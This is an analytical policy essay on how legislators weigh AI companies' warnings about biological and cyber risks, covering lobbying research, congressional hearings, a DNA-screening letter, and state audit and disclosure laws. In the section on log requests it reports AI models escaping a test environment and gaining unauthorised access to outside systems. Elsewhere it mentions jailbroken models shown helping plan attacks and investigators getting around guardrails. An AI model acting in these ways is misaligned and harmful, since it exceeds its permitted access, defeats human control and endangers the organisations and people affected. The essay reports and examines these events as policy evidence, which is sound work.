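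Safeguards make Amodei's written forecast harder to judge, because it applied only if developers didn't put appropriate guardrails in place. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 two months before the forecast period began. A lack of attacks could therefore mean either that such safeguards prevented them or that there was nothing to prevent.

The word "appropriate" also makes the forecast harder to prove wrong. Zhang's participants got sensitive answers fairly easily, and the Government Accountability Office's investigators got around the guardrails on four platforms in 2026. If an attack had followed, Amodei could have said that those guardrails were not appropriate. To make a prediction testable, a forecaster should say in advance which guardrails would be enough and what tests of an unprotected model should show by a given date.

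Amodei correctly predicted in 2023 that the models' knowledge would improve quickly, which his critics could fairly have doubted at the time. His claim that this knowledge could lead to attacks had the weakest basis, and it still has the weakest evidence two or three years later.

### Cyber capability as a contrast

Anthropic's April 2026 warning about the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview was much easier to check. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own test, and the model completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

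Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. But one success is enough to show that a model can do something at all. An attacker can also try again. With a 30% chance each time, four independent attempts would give about a 76% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁴), although a defender who noticed the first attempt might stop the rest.

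Testers can run a simulated attack repeatedly without recruiting anyone, and they can see whether the model reached its target. Hong and colleagues needed 153 people and eight weeks, and had only nine successes to compare. When a developer finds a flaw in a company's software, the company can also confirm it by reproducing it. Amodei's biology forecast, by contrast, concerned models that did not yet exist, so no test could have confirmed it in 2023.

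The institute's result counters the suspicion that Anthropic made up the model's hacking ability. But people who shared Yann LeCun's suspicion of Anthropic's earlier hacking report still have good reasons to doubt the larger claims. The result doesn't show that the model could break into a network with alert defenders, and if the simulated network had none, the success rate would overstate how well the model would do against a well-protected company.

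A sceptic should also ask how much Mythos Preview adds to what attackers already have, a question that Gryphon's study left open for biology. If a cheaper model that anyone can download could find most of the same flaws, withholding Mythos Preview would protect people much less than the announcement implied. Testers could find out by giving both models the same software and the same number of attempts, which would take far less time than another laboratory trial.

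## How legislators use company warnings and studies

Few legislators have time to read system cards or reports of laboratory trials, so they learn about the evidence mostly from staff, witnesses and lobbyists. Political scientists have studied how legislators take in such information, but mostly on subjects like farming, veterans and universities rather than AI.

### Help for legislators who already agree

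*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff 2006) argues that most lobbying is not an attempt to change legislators' minds, which may also be true of AI companies' warnings. Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, avoid their opponents and seldom approach the undecided, which would be a strange way to persuade anyone. Buying votes doesn't explain this pattern well either. One analysis the paper discusses implied that farm groups had won votes on a 1985 bill by raising their contributions by only $180, and the paper remarks that at this price legislators were practically giving their votes away.

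Hall and Deardorff's explanation is that legislators are short of time. A senator who wants to influence a law has to draft proposals, negotiate and build a coalition, and she cares about more issues than her office can handle. Lobbyists supply research, political intelligence and labour, so an ally can do more of what she already wanted to do. They compare this help to a matching grant because it adds to work the office is already doing.

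Suppose a legislator's office can spend 20 hours a month on AI, and a bill on testing models takes 60 hours to prepare. The office would need three months to prepare it alone. If a company's policy staff did half the work, the office would need only six weeks, even if the legislator's views stayed the same.

If this is right, a warning can influence the law without persuading any opponents, and even a weak study is useful to an ally who needs something to cite. Who chooses to hear a warning also matters. In 2023 Amodei offered a private briefing to any interested senator, and any who accepted were probably already worried.

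Hall and Deardorff built their theory on general knowledge of Congress, and they accept that lobbyists sometimes persuade legislators. I suspect lobbyists do so more often on AI than on farm subsidies, because few legislators had a settled view of AI when the warnings began.

### Who testifies to Congress

In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You catalogued 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional committee hearings between 1960 and 2018. Of the witnesses whose affiliation they could identify, 25% came from federal agencies, about 17% from business (corporations, trade associations and agricultural groups), and about 8% from universities and think tanks combined.

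These categories are based on each witness's employer. A RAND researcher counts as a think-tank witness no matter who paid for the research, so the figures don't measure how much of the testimony relies on industry-funded research.

The committee's chair has the final say over most invitations, although the minority party may call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. Congress now hears from about a fifth as many witnesses as it did in the late 1970s, so each invitation matters more. At the 2023 hearing on AI, the three people invited were the only witnesses who could comment on the biology.

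Ban and colleagues also tried to measure how much analysis different witnesses provide. They took transcripts of House hearings over roughly two decades and counted words that tend to appear in analytical statements. Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, while private citizens and religious groups used the lowest. The difference was modest, with an official using about 32 more of them than a private citizen in an average testimony of 1,923 words. The method counts words without checking accuracy, so a confident extrapolation from bad data would score well.

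Committees invite more officials and researchers when they are exploring a subject without a bill in front of them. Once they have a bill to consider, they turn more to unions, trade associations and membership groups, who can tell them which interests will support or fight it. The 2023 hearing fits this pattern, since senators were looking for principles for a future law and two of the three witnesses were professors.

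In 1995 the new Republican leadership in the House closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had given Congress its own analysis of new technologies. In a finding especially relevant to AI, the committees that had relied most on Congress's internal expertise then invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses. Committees apparently need some expertise of their own to know which outside experts to call and what to ask them.

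Money may also influence who gets a private meeting. The Scholars Strategy Network describes a field experiment in which 19% of people presented to congressional offices as donors met senior staff, compared with 5% of those presented as constituents. AI executives are among the largest donors in the country, though much of their money goes to outside political groups rather than to the legislators they meet.

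### How much legislators discount an interested source

Officials say they trust businesses less than other sources. In a survey of 173 congressional staff and federal employees reported by Associations Now (2019), 59% trusted political information from individual businesses, compared with 61% for lobbyists, 79% for think tanks and about 80% for trade associations. If staff still think this way, they may receive a study more warmly when the Frontier Model Forum announces it than when one of its members does, although the same companies paid for it.

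People who say they distrust a source can still be influenced by it. Cruz's *Unreliable yet influential?* reports a survey experiment with about 300 Chilean politicians, from local councillors to members of the national congress, which first measured their trust in different sources. On a seven-point scale, they gave interest groups an average of 4.3, and academics and a government agency 5.5. They trusted an association of private banks least, at 3.6.

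Cruz then showed the politicians short descriptions of three policies, each with benefits and drawbacks, and varied only who had raised the drawbacks. The source made no significant difference to their ratings. Politicians who read that an academic had criticised a housing policy rated the policy 5.5 out of 10, and those who read the same criticism from an interest group rated it 5.4, although the politicians trusted the academic far more.

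Cruz concludes that distrust doesn't make interest groups less persuasive. But nobody read a version without the criticism, so equal ratings could mean that both sources persuaded the politicians or that neither did. Cruz acknowledges that the messages may have been too brief to have much effect. He also suggests that the source might matter more when it takes an unexpected position, such as a business group supporting higher taxes on its own industry. An AI company's warning about its own model is closer to that case than to the ones he tested.

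In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) observed what legislators did rather than asking them. They persuaded three lobbyists in two American states to brief randomly chosen legislators on pending bills. In a southern state, a disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans briefed some legislators in person, and a legislative staffer gave others the same information.

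Legislators assigned to the campaigner co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills he was to discuss with them, compared with 16.3% in the comparison group. The figure for the staff member was 26.7%, partly because he happened to draw more popular bills. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated his effect at 4 percentage points. In three further experiments, lobbyists for colleges sent research to legislators in a northern state and asked them to tweet their support. The research had no detectable effect, but hardly anyone in any group tweeted, so a small effect would have been hard to detect.

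Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists. I'm less sure that caution explains the result, since the campaigner was not a highly paid professional. The legislators may instead have known and relied on the staff member. Either way, the same facts had more influence when they came from inside the legislature, so legislators may pay more attention to a finding about AI from the Government Accountability Office than to the same finding from Anthropic.

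A company can also give staff a false idea of what voters want. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2022) surveyed senior congressional staff for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* and found that they misjudged their constituents' opinions. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information had more skewed perceptions. Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also found, in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, that congressional offices seek out the opinions of interested parties.

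### The letter on synthetic DNA

On 4 June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter to Congress, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The letter concerns companies that make DNA and RNA from genetic sequences sent by customers. This material is useful for medical research but could also help someone build a virus. Screening means checking whether the sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a good reason to want it.

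The AI executives asked Congress to make screening compulsory. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* that they also wanted sellers to record their orders and the exact specifications of what they sold, to help investigators after an attack. The signatories wrote that there was "a real possibility" that AI would "meaningfully erode" the knowledge barriers to biological weapons. This is much more cautious than Amodei's spoken testimony in 2023, and it avoids his mistake of giving a date.

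Two think tanks organised the letter, the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and the nonpartisan Institute for Progress. They already had a bill to support, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced on 29 January, more than four months earlier. According to Bergeson and Hutton (2026) in *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require sellers to screen both orders and customers, with exemptions for clearly harmless products.

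This is close to what Hall and Deardorff would predict. The letter did not have to persuade Cotton or Klobuchar. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it was a chance to show lawmakers that AI companies and DNA sellers had the same concern, and called the proposal "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". A senator's staff has to do a lot of work to find out which industries will fight a bill, and the letter saved them some of that work.

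The bill had not advanced by 15 June, when the bill tracker wtfvote.us (2026) still listed its latest action as referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Eleven days is too short a time to judge the letter's influence, but the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### What the letter reveals about motives

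Critics such as David Sacks say that AI companies use frightening claims to win rules that burden their competitors. The June letter is a useful test of this claim because its proposed screening law would cost DNA sellers money, not AI start-ups. The law also wouldn't keep open-weight models off the market. If anything, it would help them, because screening works whichever model an attacker used, which weakens the case for restricting any of them. Alexandr Wang of Meta, which built its strategy on open-weight models, also signed the letter.

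A request that doesn't burden the company making it is weak evidence of sincerity. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would also welcome a safeguard that Congress imposed on another industry. Suppose a legislator thinks a company is equally likely to be sincerely worried, to want to deflect regulation, or to want to burden its rivals. Suppose also that sincere and deflecting companies would each sign a letter requesting such a safeguard 90% of the time, and rival-burdening ones 30% of the time. After seeing the signature, she should lower the probability that the company wants to burden its rivals from 33% to about 14%. The other two probabilities rise to about 43% each, so the signature doesn't help her tell sincerity from deflection.

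To tell a sincere warning from an attempt to deflect regulation, a legislator would have to ask whether the company also supports rules that bind itself. A company trying to deflect regulation would say that screening makes such rules unnecessary. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would let the government block his own company's models, so they are better evidence about his motives than his signature in June.

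The DNA manufacturers who signed, including Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, are less persuasive witnesses than they first seem. They were asking for a rule on their own industry, but many leading American biotech firms already meet the bill's standards, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), so a legal requirement would cost these firms little and raise costs for competitors that don't yet screen. Critics accuse AI companies of seeking rules that burden their competitors, but here that motive fits the DNA industry better.

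Sayash Kapoor had no such commercial interest in screening that I know of. He is a Princeton researcher and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, a book critical of exaggerated claims about AI. His signature is good evidence that the policy is sensible, but weaker evidence about the AI threat, because one can support screening without believing much in that threat. Scientists have known for more than 20 years that they can reconstruct viruses from synthetic DNA, as The Decoder notes in *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

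I think the letter's main strength as advice to legislators is that screening would be worth having even if AI's contribution were small. The evidence on whether AI helps novices in a laboratory is thin, so a law restricting models might turn out to be unnecessary. Even with screening, an attacker might find a foreign seller beyond the reach of American law or obtain a dangerous organism some other way.

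### Briefings and roundtables in April 2026

Congress heard about Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit serious security flaws, mostly in private or semi-private meetings. OpenAI told Axios that its classified briefing for House Homeland Security staff was one of several it gave to House and Senate committees that week, and that it also briefed the White House. At the Homeland Security briefing, staff also discussed a White House memo accusing China of copying American models. The companies and the committee's leaders largely agreed on foreign competition.

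In a separate briefing that month, committee members watched a demonstration of how "jailbroken" models, which had lost their safeguards, could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger, a Republican from Texas, told reporters that what he had seen "with just a short amount of time typing in questions" was very scary. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said Congress was "light years behind".

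Both men were responding to how easily the answers came. In the remarks Axios quotes, neither mentioned how much of the same information a search engine would have provided. A vivid demonstration makes it easy to forget to ask for that comparison, though people have long carried out shootings and bombings without chatbots.

On 16 April a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that many members openly worried about the Mythos disclosure. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI was going to kill us, but that the government should seriously fund safety research.

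Other members brought up pornographic images, energy use, federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots, and the possibility that a model might refuse on moral grounds to help American forces kill. Anthropic had disclosed something fairly specific about hacking, but within one meeting it became one of many worries. Even legislators who are sincerely alarmed by a warning may not know which bill to write in response.

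### The request for logs

By August some legislators were asking for evidence they could check. In July OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during Anthropic's own tests. These incidents were failures of control rather than misuse by people, but they made the companies' statements about hacking harder to dismiss.

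MeriTalk reports that on 10 August, 19 House members asked Speaker Mike Johnson to arrange immediate hearings with Altman and Amodei. The members, led by Democrats Greg Casar and Delia Ramirez, wrote that the public deserved to know what had caused the incidents and whether the companies had been negligent. In a letter to Amodei the same day, 23 members complained that Anthropic had "yet to release the relevant logs".

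A log records what the model did at each step. An outside expert can use it to check a company's account of an incident and find things the company overlooked or left out. The House Democrats asked for the raw logs, going considerably further than the senators had in 2023.

But they had no power to get it. When MeriTalk published its report, neither chief executive had answered publicly, and Johnson's spokesman had not responded to a request for comment.

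### Sworn questions in New York

The New York City Council got the companies to appear on 5 October but had less success getting numbers from them. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked each company's witness to quantify the risk from AI "in the worst case catastrophic scenario". Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none was remotely acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best", according to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News.

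Dwyer's answer makes some sense if the catastrophe is the end of humanity, but for almost any smaller disaster the probability matters a great deal. Suppose a law would cost $2 billion and halve the chance of an attack that would do $100 billion of damage. If the chance is 10%, the law prevents $5 billion of expected damage, well over its cost. If the chance is 1%, it prevents only $0.5 billion, a quarter of its cost.

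The other companies also avoided giving a figure. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reports that Alice Friend of Google said the science was not yet rigorous enough to assign precise probabilities to certain catastrophic risks. Shane Cahill of Meta said he didn't want to be imprecise. But Logan Graham of Anthropic said his company had spent four years trying to quantify risks, including biological and cyber ones, and that it published reports on how likely it thought some of these threats were.

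Friend was right that precise probabilities can't be measured, because there have been too few catastrophes to calculate them from. But companies have other measurements, such as a model's success rate on dangerous questions and the uplift it gives novices. Menin would probably have learned more by asking for those. A witness can't easily say that science has no way to measure them, because companies have paid for studies that do.

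Menin also asked the witnesses to commit, under oath, to withholding any model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. Dwyer replied that OpenAI would not release models it did not consider safe, which leaves the decision with OpenAI. She added that outside parties and the American and British governments contributed to its evaluations, and conceded that voluntary commitments and self-regulation were not enough.

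### The dispute over closed sessions

The best argument for closed briefings is that legislators can see evidence that would be dangerous to publish, such as proof that a model has found a way into a hospital's network. They can ask how the attack works and learn which systems need protection before attackers find out. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, has held private roundtables with AI executives. He told Axios that such contacts help the committee identify risks and ensure that Congress is "asking the right questions".

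In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy say they think secrecy has already done serious damage. They point to the nine "AI Insight Forums" that Senator Schumer held in 2023, where technology executives got extraordinary access to senators while reporters and the public could not watch or assess the claims. The Senate never released a comprehensive record. They also note that the 9/11 Commission, before which Rotenberg testified, valued public hearings and an open record even on matters of national security.

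They also argue that the closed meetings helped defeat legislation. Several bipartisan AI bills failed while Schumer was majority leader, and they say that without public hearings neither the press nor voters understood the proposals well enough to demand action. I doubt the closed meetings mattered much, because senators held public hearings on AI the same year, including the one at which Amodei testified, and those didn't produce a federal law either. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

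Their complaint about unchecked claims is much stronger. Casagrande previewed RAND's results at one of these forums, and the published figures only partly supported what he said. If senators had questioned him at an open hearing, a statistician watching could have pointed out the next day the questions they had missed, such as how many teams there had been.

Secrecy can also leave the public with an alarming conclusion but not the evidence for it. After the demonstration in April, Pfluger and Ogles told the public that it had been frightening, but the public saw none of the answers that frightened them. The same was true when Amodei reported the reactions of unnamed officials in 2023. In both cases, listeners learned that someone had been convinced but couldn't judge whether the evidence justified it.

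A committee could divide its session, questioning a company in public about its methods, funding and success rates, then examining the dangerous details in private. It could also invite an independent scientist with a security clearance to the private part. This would answer Hickok and Rotenberg's objection about rebuttal fairly well without making those details public.

### Former employees as witnesses

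At the New York hearing, people who had recently left Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also described a reckless culture at the companies. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, said that the firms worked like start-ups that "move fast, break things, fix them later". The companies' witnesses said that the firms were intensely focused on safety.

Hearing from former employees gave the council an independent insider's view, which a classified briefing from one company can't provide. Former employees know how a company makes decisions, and they no longer need its approval to keep their jobs. A legislator who hears only from the company has to guess what an insider with different interests would say. Former employees also make it riskier for a company's witness to give a misleading answer, since a former colleague may contradict it the same afternoon.

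Former employees are not neutral. Some still own shares, and some left after a quarrel. Coxon had become a leading campaigner for regulation by the time he testified. One proposal before the council would give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. This would encourage people who might otherwise fear the consequences to come forward, but it would also give them a financial reason to find violations, which legislators would have to consider when weighing their testimony.

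It also matters what a former employee is testifying about. Coxon had direct knowledge of how engineers at Anthropic worked, but his statement that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction, was a forecast. Having worked at a frontier developer may make such a forecast somewhat better informed, but the council had no way to check it, which is also the weakness of an executive's estimate. Because the forecast was about loss of control, it was also little help in judging whether a malicious person could use Claude to make a virus.

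### How party politics changed the response

President Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax", and in late September he signed an agreement with AI companies that largely lets them police themselves. A Republican in Congress who acts on a company's warning therefore has to disagree with the president about whether there is anything to worry about. In August MeriTalk described Trump and his top aides as largely dismissing AI's potential harms. Speaker Johnson has said Congress should set up safeguards "without smothering the whole marketplace with red tape".

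Party doesn't fully determine how legislators respond to the warnings. Pfluger, Ogles and Crane are all Republicans, and all three sounded frightened in April. But expressing fear in a corridor is politically much easier than voting to restrict an industry that the president supports. The DNA bill probably appeals to both parties partly because it lets legislators such as Cotton respond to a danger that AI may make worse without regulating AI companies.

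AI companies disagree about what Congress should do, so legislators can't simply follow the industry's advice. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported in September that OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical and said the talks risked letting the industry police itself. Just before this, several chief executives had seemed to unite behind regulation. Johnson told CNN that he favoured a "partnership" with the companies.

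Voters may have more influence than any of these companies. Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls from the November elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so it is unclear how many voters were thinking about biological weapons and how many about noisy data centres near their homes. Hickok and Rotenberg also cite Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026.

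In January Democrats will control both chambers of Congress while a Republican remains president. Ban and colleagues found that under divided government, committees considering legislation invite fewer executive branch officials and more people from universities and think tanks, presumably because the majority distrusts agencies that answer to the other party's president. If the pattern holds, the new committees may hear less from the government scientists who test frontier models and more from think tanks, some of which share funders with the AI companies.

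## Rules and checks that let outsiders verify company claims

Members of the new Congress in 2027 will depend on AI developers for test results unless someone else can check them. A company can make a warning more believable by letting outsiders verify it, and several recent laws require developers to allow some checking. Most of these laws give the evidence to officials or hired auditors and a summary to legislators.

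### California's ban on false statements

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a framework explaining how it sets its capability thresholds and what it does when a model crosses one. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far third-party evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

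These duties would not have required Anthropic to reveal much about the Gryphon study. A summary can leave out the number of questions, the success rates and the contractor's name. Developers may also redact trade secrets and anything that could threaten public safety, but they must normally describe what they removed and why.

SB 53 also bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The ban doesn't depend on the audience, so it appears to cover sworn testimony, closed briefings and public essays. Section 1001, the federal false-statements law, probably covers only some of the briefings and none of the essays. California's ban applies to exaggeration as well as false reassurance, so a company that presented a weak study as strong evidence could violate it.

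California's law is also stricter than section 1001 about honest mistakes, because it excuses a false statement only if the speaker made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company's study finds that its model raised beginners' success rate by ten percentage points, but an executive who never read the study sincerely tells senators that the model made beginners ten times as successful. The executive has not committed perjury, but the company might have broken California's law.

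The definition of catastrophic risk limits the ban. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A false claim about how much a model helps human hackers may therefore fall outside the ban.

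The definition also excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in a similar form. A court deciding whether a claim about biology concerned a catastrophic risk might therefore need a comparison with the internet, which Gryphon's study lacked.

Only the state's attorney general can sue, and only large developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earns $35 billion a year, or about $1 million every 15 minutes. The bill originally allowed fines of $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis, and legislators added the good-faith exception while amending it. Publicity from losing a case would probably hurt a publicly traded company much more than the fine.

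One objection raised in the LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* is that the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to avoid the subject entirely. This is a real drawback, because legislators would lose honest warnings along with false ones. But large developers must publish their risk assessments, so they can't stay completely silent. The ban is more likely to discourage voluntary forecasts, which are also the statements outsiders find hardest to check.

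A company accused of misleading Congress would probably argue that the First Amendment protects its right to petition the government. Federal law can also override SB 53. If Congress replaced state AI laws with a national one that had no similar ban on misleading statements, misleading Congress would become less risky for companies.

California's incident-reporting rules do less to check claims about misuse. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but most of the kinds listed require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 would probably not have counted as one.

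### New York's reports and Illinois' audits

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now shares whole sentences with California's law and probably includes a similar ban on false statements.

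New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The reports go to the Department of Financial Services, which may pass them to other government bodies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Law firms' summaries of the fines differ. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a maximum of $1 million per violation, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

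Neither California nor New York requires an audit. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an early draft of SB 53 would have required one every year, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law left this out. In July 2026, Illinois became the only state with such a requirement, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

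The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. But the company may make her work on its premises and forbid her to copy documents or take notes. She would then have trouble proving what she had seen if the company disputed her findings.

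Illinois has the same ban on false statements as California, and auditors must check compliance with the part of the law that contains it. They could compare a chief executive's testimony to a committee with the company's unredacted test results. Auditors may not see this as their job, since most of that part of the law concerns frameworks and reports. A committee could encourage them by sending them a transcript of the testimony.

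The audit mainly tests whether a developer has followed the rules and its own framework, not whether it has judged the danger correctly. A developer could pass even if it set its biological threshold so high that no model would cross it for years.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The developer makes the redactions, and it also chooses and pays the auditor. The law bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the developer can hire a different auditor the next year.

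Fines in Illinois reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can seek them, according to Latham & Watkins. The firm expects developers to struggle to find auditors, because accounting firms may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack experience with formal audits or independence from the developers.

### California's rules for auditors

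In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws about the people who check AI systems. From 2029, auditors must join a public register before carrying out any AI audit needed to comply with state law, under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not assess their own work, so a firm like Gryphon that had written a developer's biological tests could not later audit those tests. Auditors must also describe any material gaps in their access.

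The audit report goes to the developer, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. An auditor can't negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit but may take one as soon as it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have required a 12-month wait. The state can remove a dishonest auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

The other law, SB 813, concerns expert bodies called independent verification organisations. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state must by January 2028 develop criteria for approving them. They may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but not fees that depend on the result. The framework is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A company that hires one of these organisations may benefit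 if it is sued over harm, because an audit carried out to the state's standards is relevant in court, though not conclusive.

Each approved organisation must report every year to the legislature on its methods and any funding changes that might affect its independence. Few other rules give legislators direct information about who pays the organisations that check companies' claims.

### The European Union and the White House accord

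The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives officials much more power than the American state laws do. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% is about $1 billion.

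The Commission can also impose those fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests, but not for false statements to a legislature. It must keep much of what it learns confidential, but an American committee can ask a company for a copy of whatever it sent to the Commission. If a company tells Congress that its model is dangerous but tells the Commission that the risk is acceptable, it should be able to explain the difference.

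The White House accord of 29 September 2026, by contrast, is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord's auditors could start work before those in Illinois, but legislators have no right to see what they find.

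| Rule | Who sees the evidence | Who pays for the checking | Maximum penalty | Covers false statements to legislators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The public sees summaries, and a state office gets confidential reports | The developer | $1 million per violation | Apparently, if they concern catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act | The public sees summaries, and the financial regulator gets incident reports | The developer | $1 million, or possibly $3 million for later violations | Probably, on the same terms |
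| Illinois SB 315 | The auditor sees unredacted documents, while the public and the state get redacted reports | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million | Apparently, on the same terms |
| California AB 1405 | The developer gets the auditor's report | Usually the developer | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | No |
| California SB 813 | The legislature gets reports on the evaluators' methods and funding | The developer, if it chooses an assessment | Loss of state approval for the evaluator | No |
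| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The developer, or the Commission for its own tests | 3% of turnover or €15 million | No |
| White House accord | The company and its auditor | The company | None | No |

### Government testers, contractors and embedded evaluators

Taxpayers fund model testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos Preview, and by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the measurement agency NIST. Developers give both agencies access to their models, sometimes before release.

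A developer that disliked a finding could legally offer less access next time. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up government reviews of new frontier models, but Latham & Watkins describes the process as voluntary. A committee that hears from an institute should ask what the institute found and what access it requested but didn't get.

A developer can usually restrict a paid contractor's tests without risk, while the contractor can be sued if it breaks its confidentiality agreement. The Illinois law regulates the relationship between developers and contractors in compliance audits, but not in separate studies that a company commissions and describes to senators.

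Outside evaluators embedded in a company could see much more than testers, who learn how one model performed on one set of tests. Embedded evaluators who attend meetings and read internal messages can also discover which tests the company ran and never mentioned. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

There is little public evidence that the companies have kept the promise. Kalkar and her colleagues described tensions over publishing findings, which suggests the parties had at least begun to discuss terms, and Anthropic had formed its partnership with Accenture. In an essay at the end of November, Amodei asked Congress to require embedded evaluators, but The Business Times' account of the essay mentions none working at Anthropic. Neither company appears to have published an embedded evaluator's report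 by early December.

Nobody can sue either company simply for breaking the promise. But California's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk might apply if a developer told legislators that independent evaluators were monitoring it while it withheld important evidence from those evaluators.

### An experiment on who should pay the checker

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old system, and the researchers changed it for the rest in four ways:

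- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plants had no control over the money.
- They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the difference didn't come simply from hiring better people.

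The plants also polluted less. Emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut theirs. If emissions followed a bell curve, this would make the average plant in the new system cleaner than about 58% of plants in the old one. Because Duflo and her colleagues changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the back-checks or the new method of payment.

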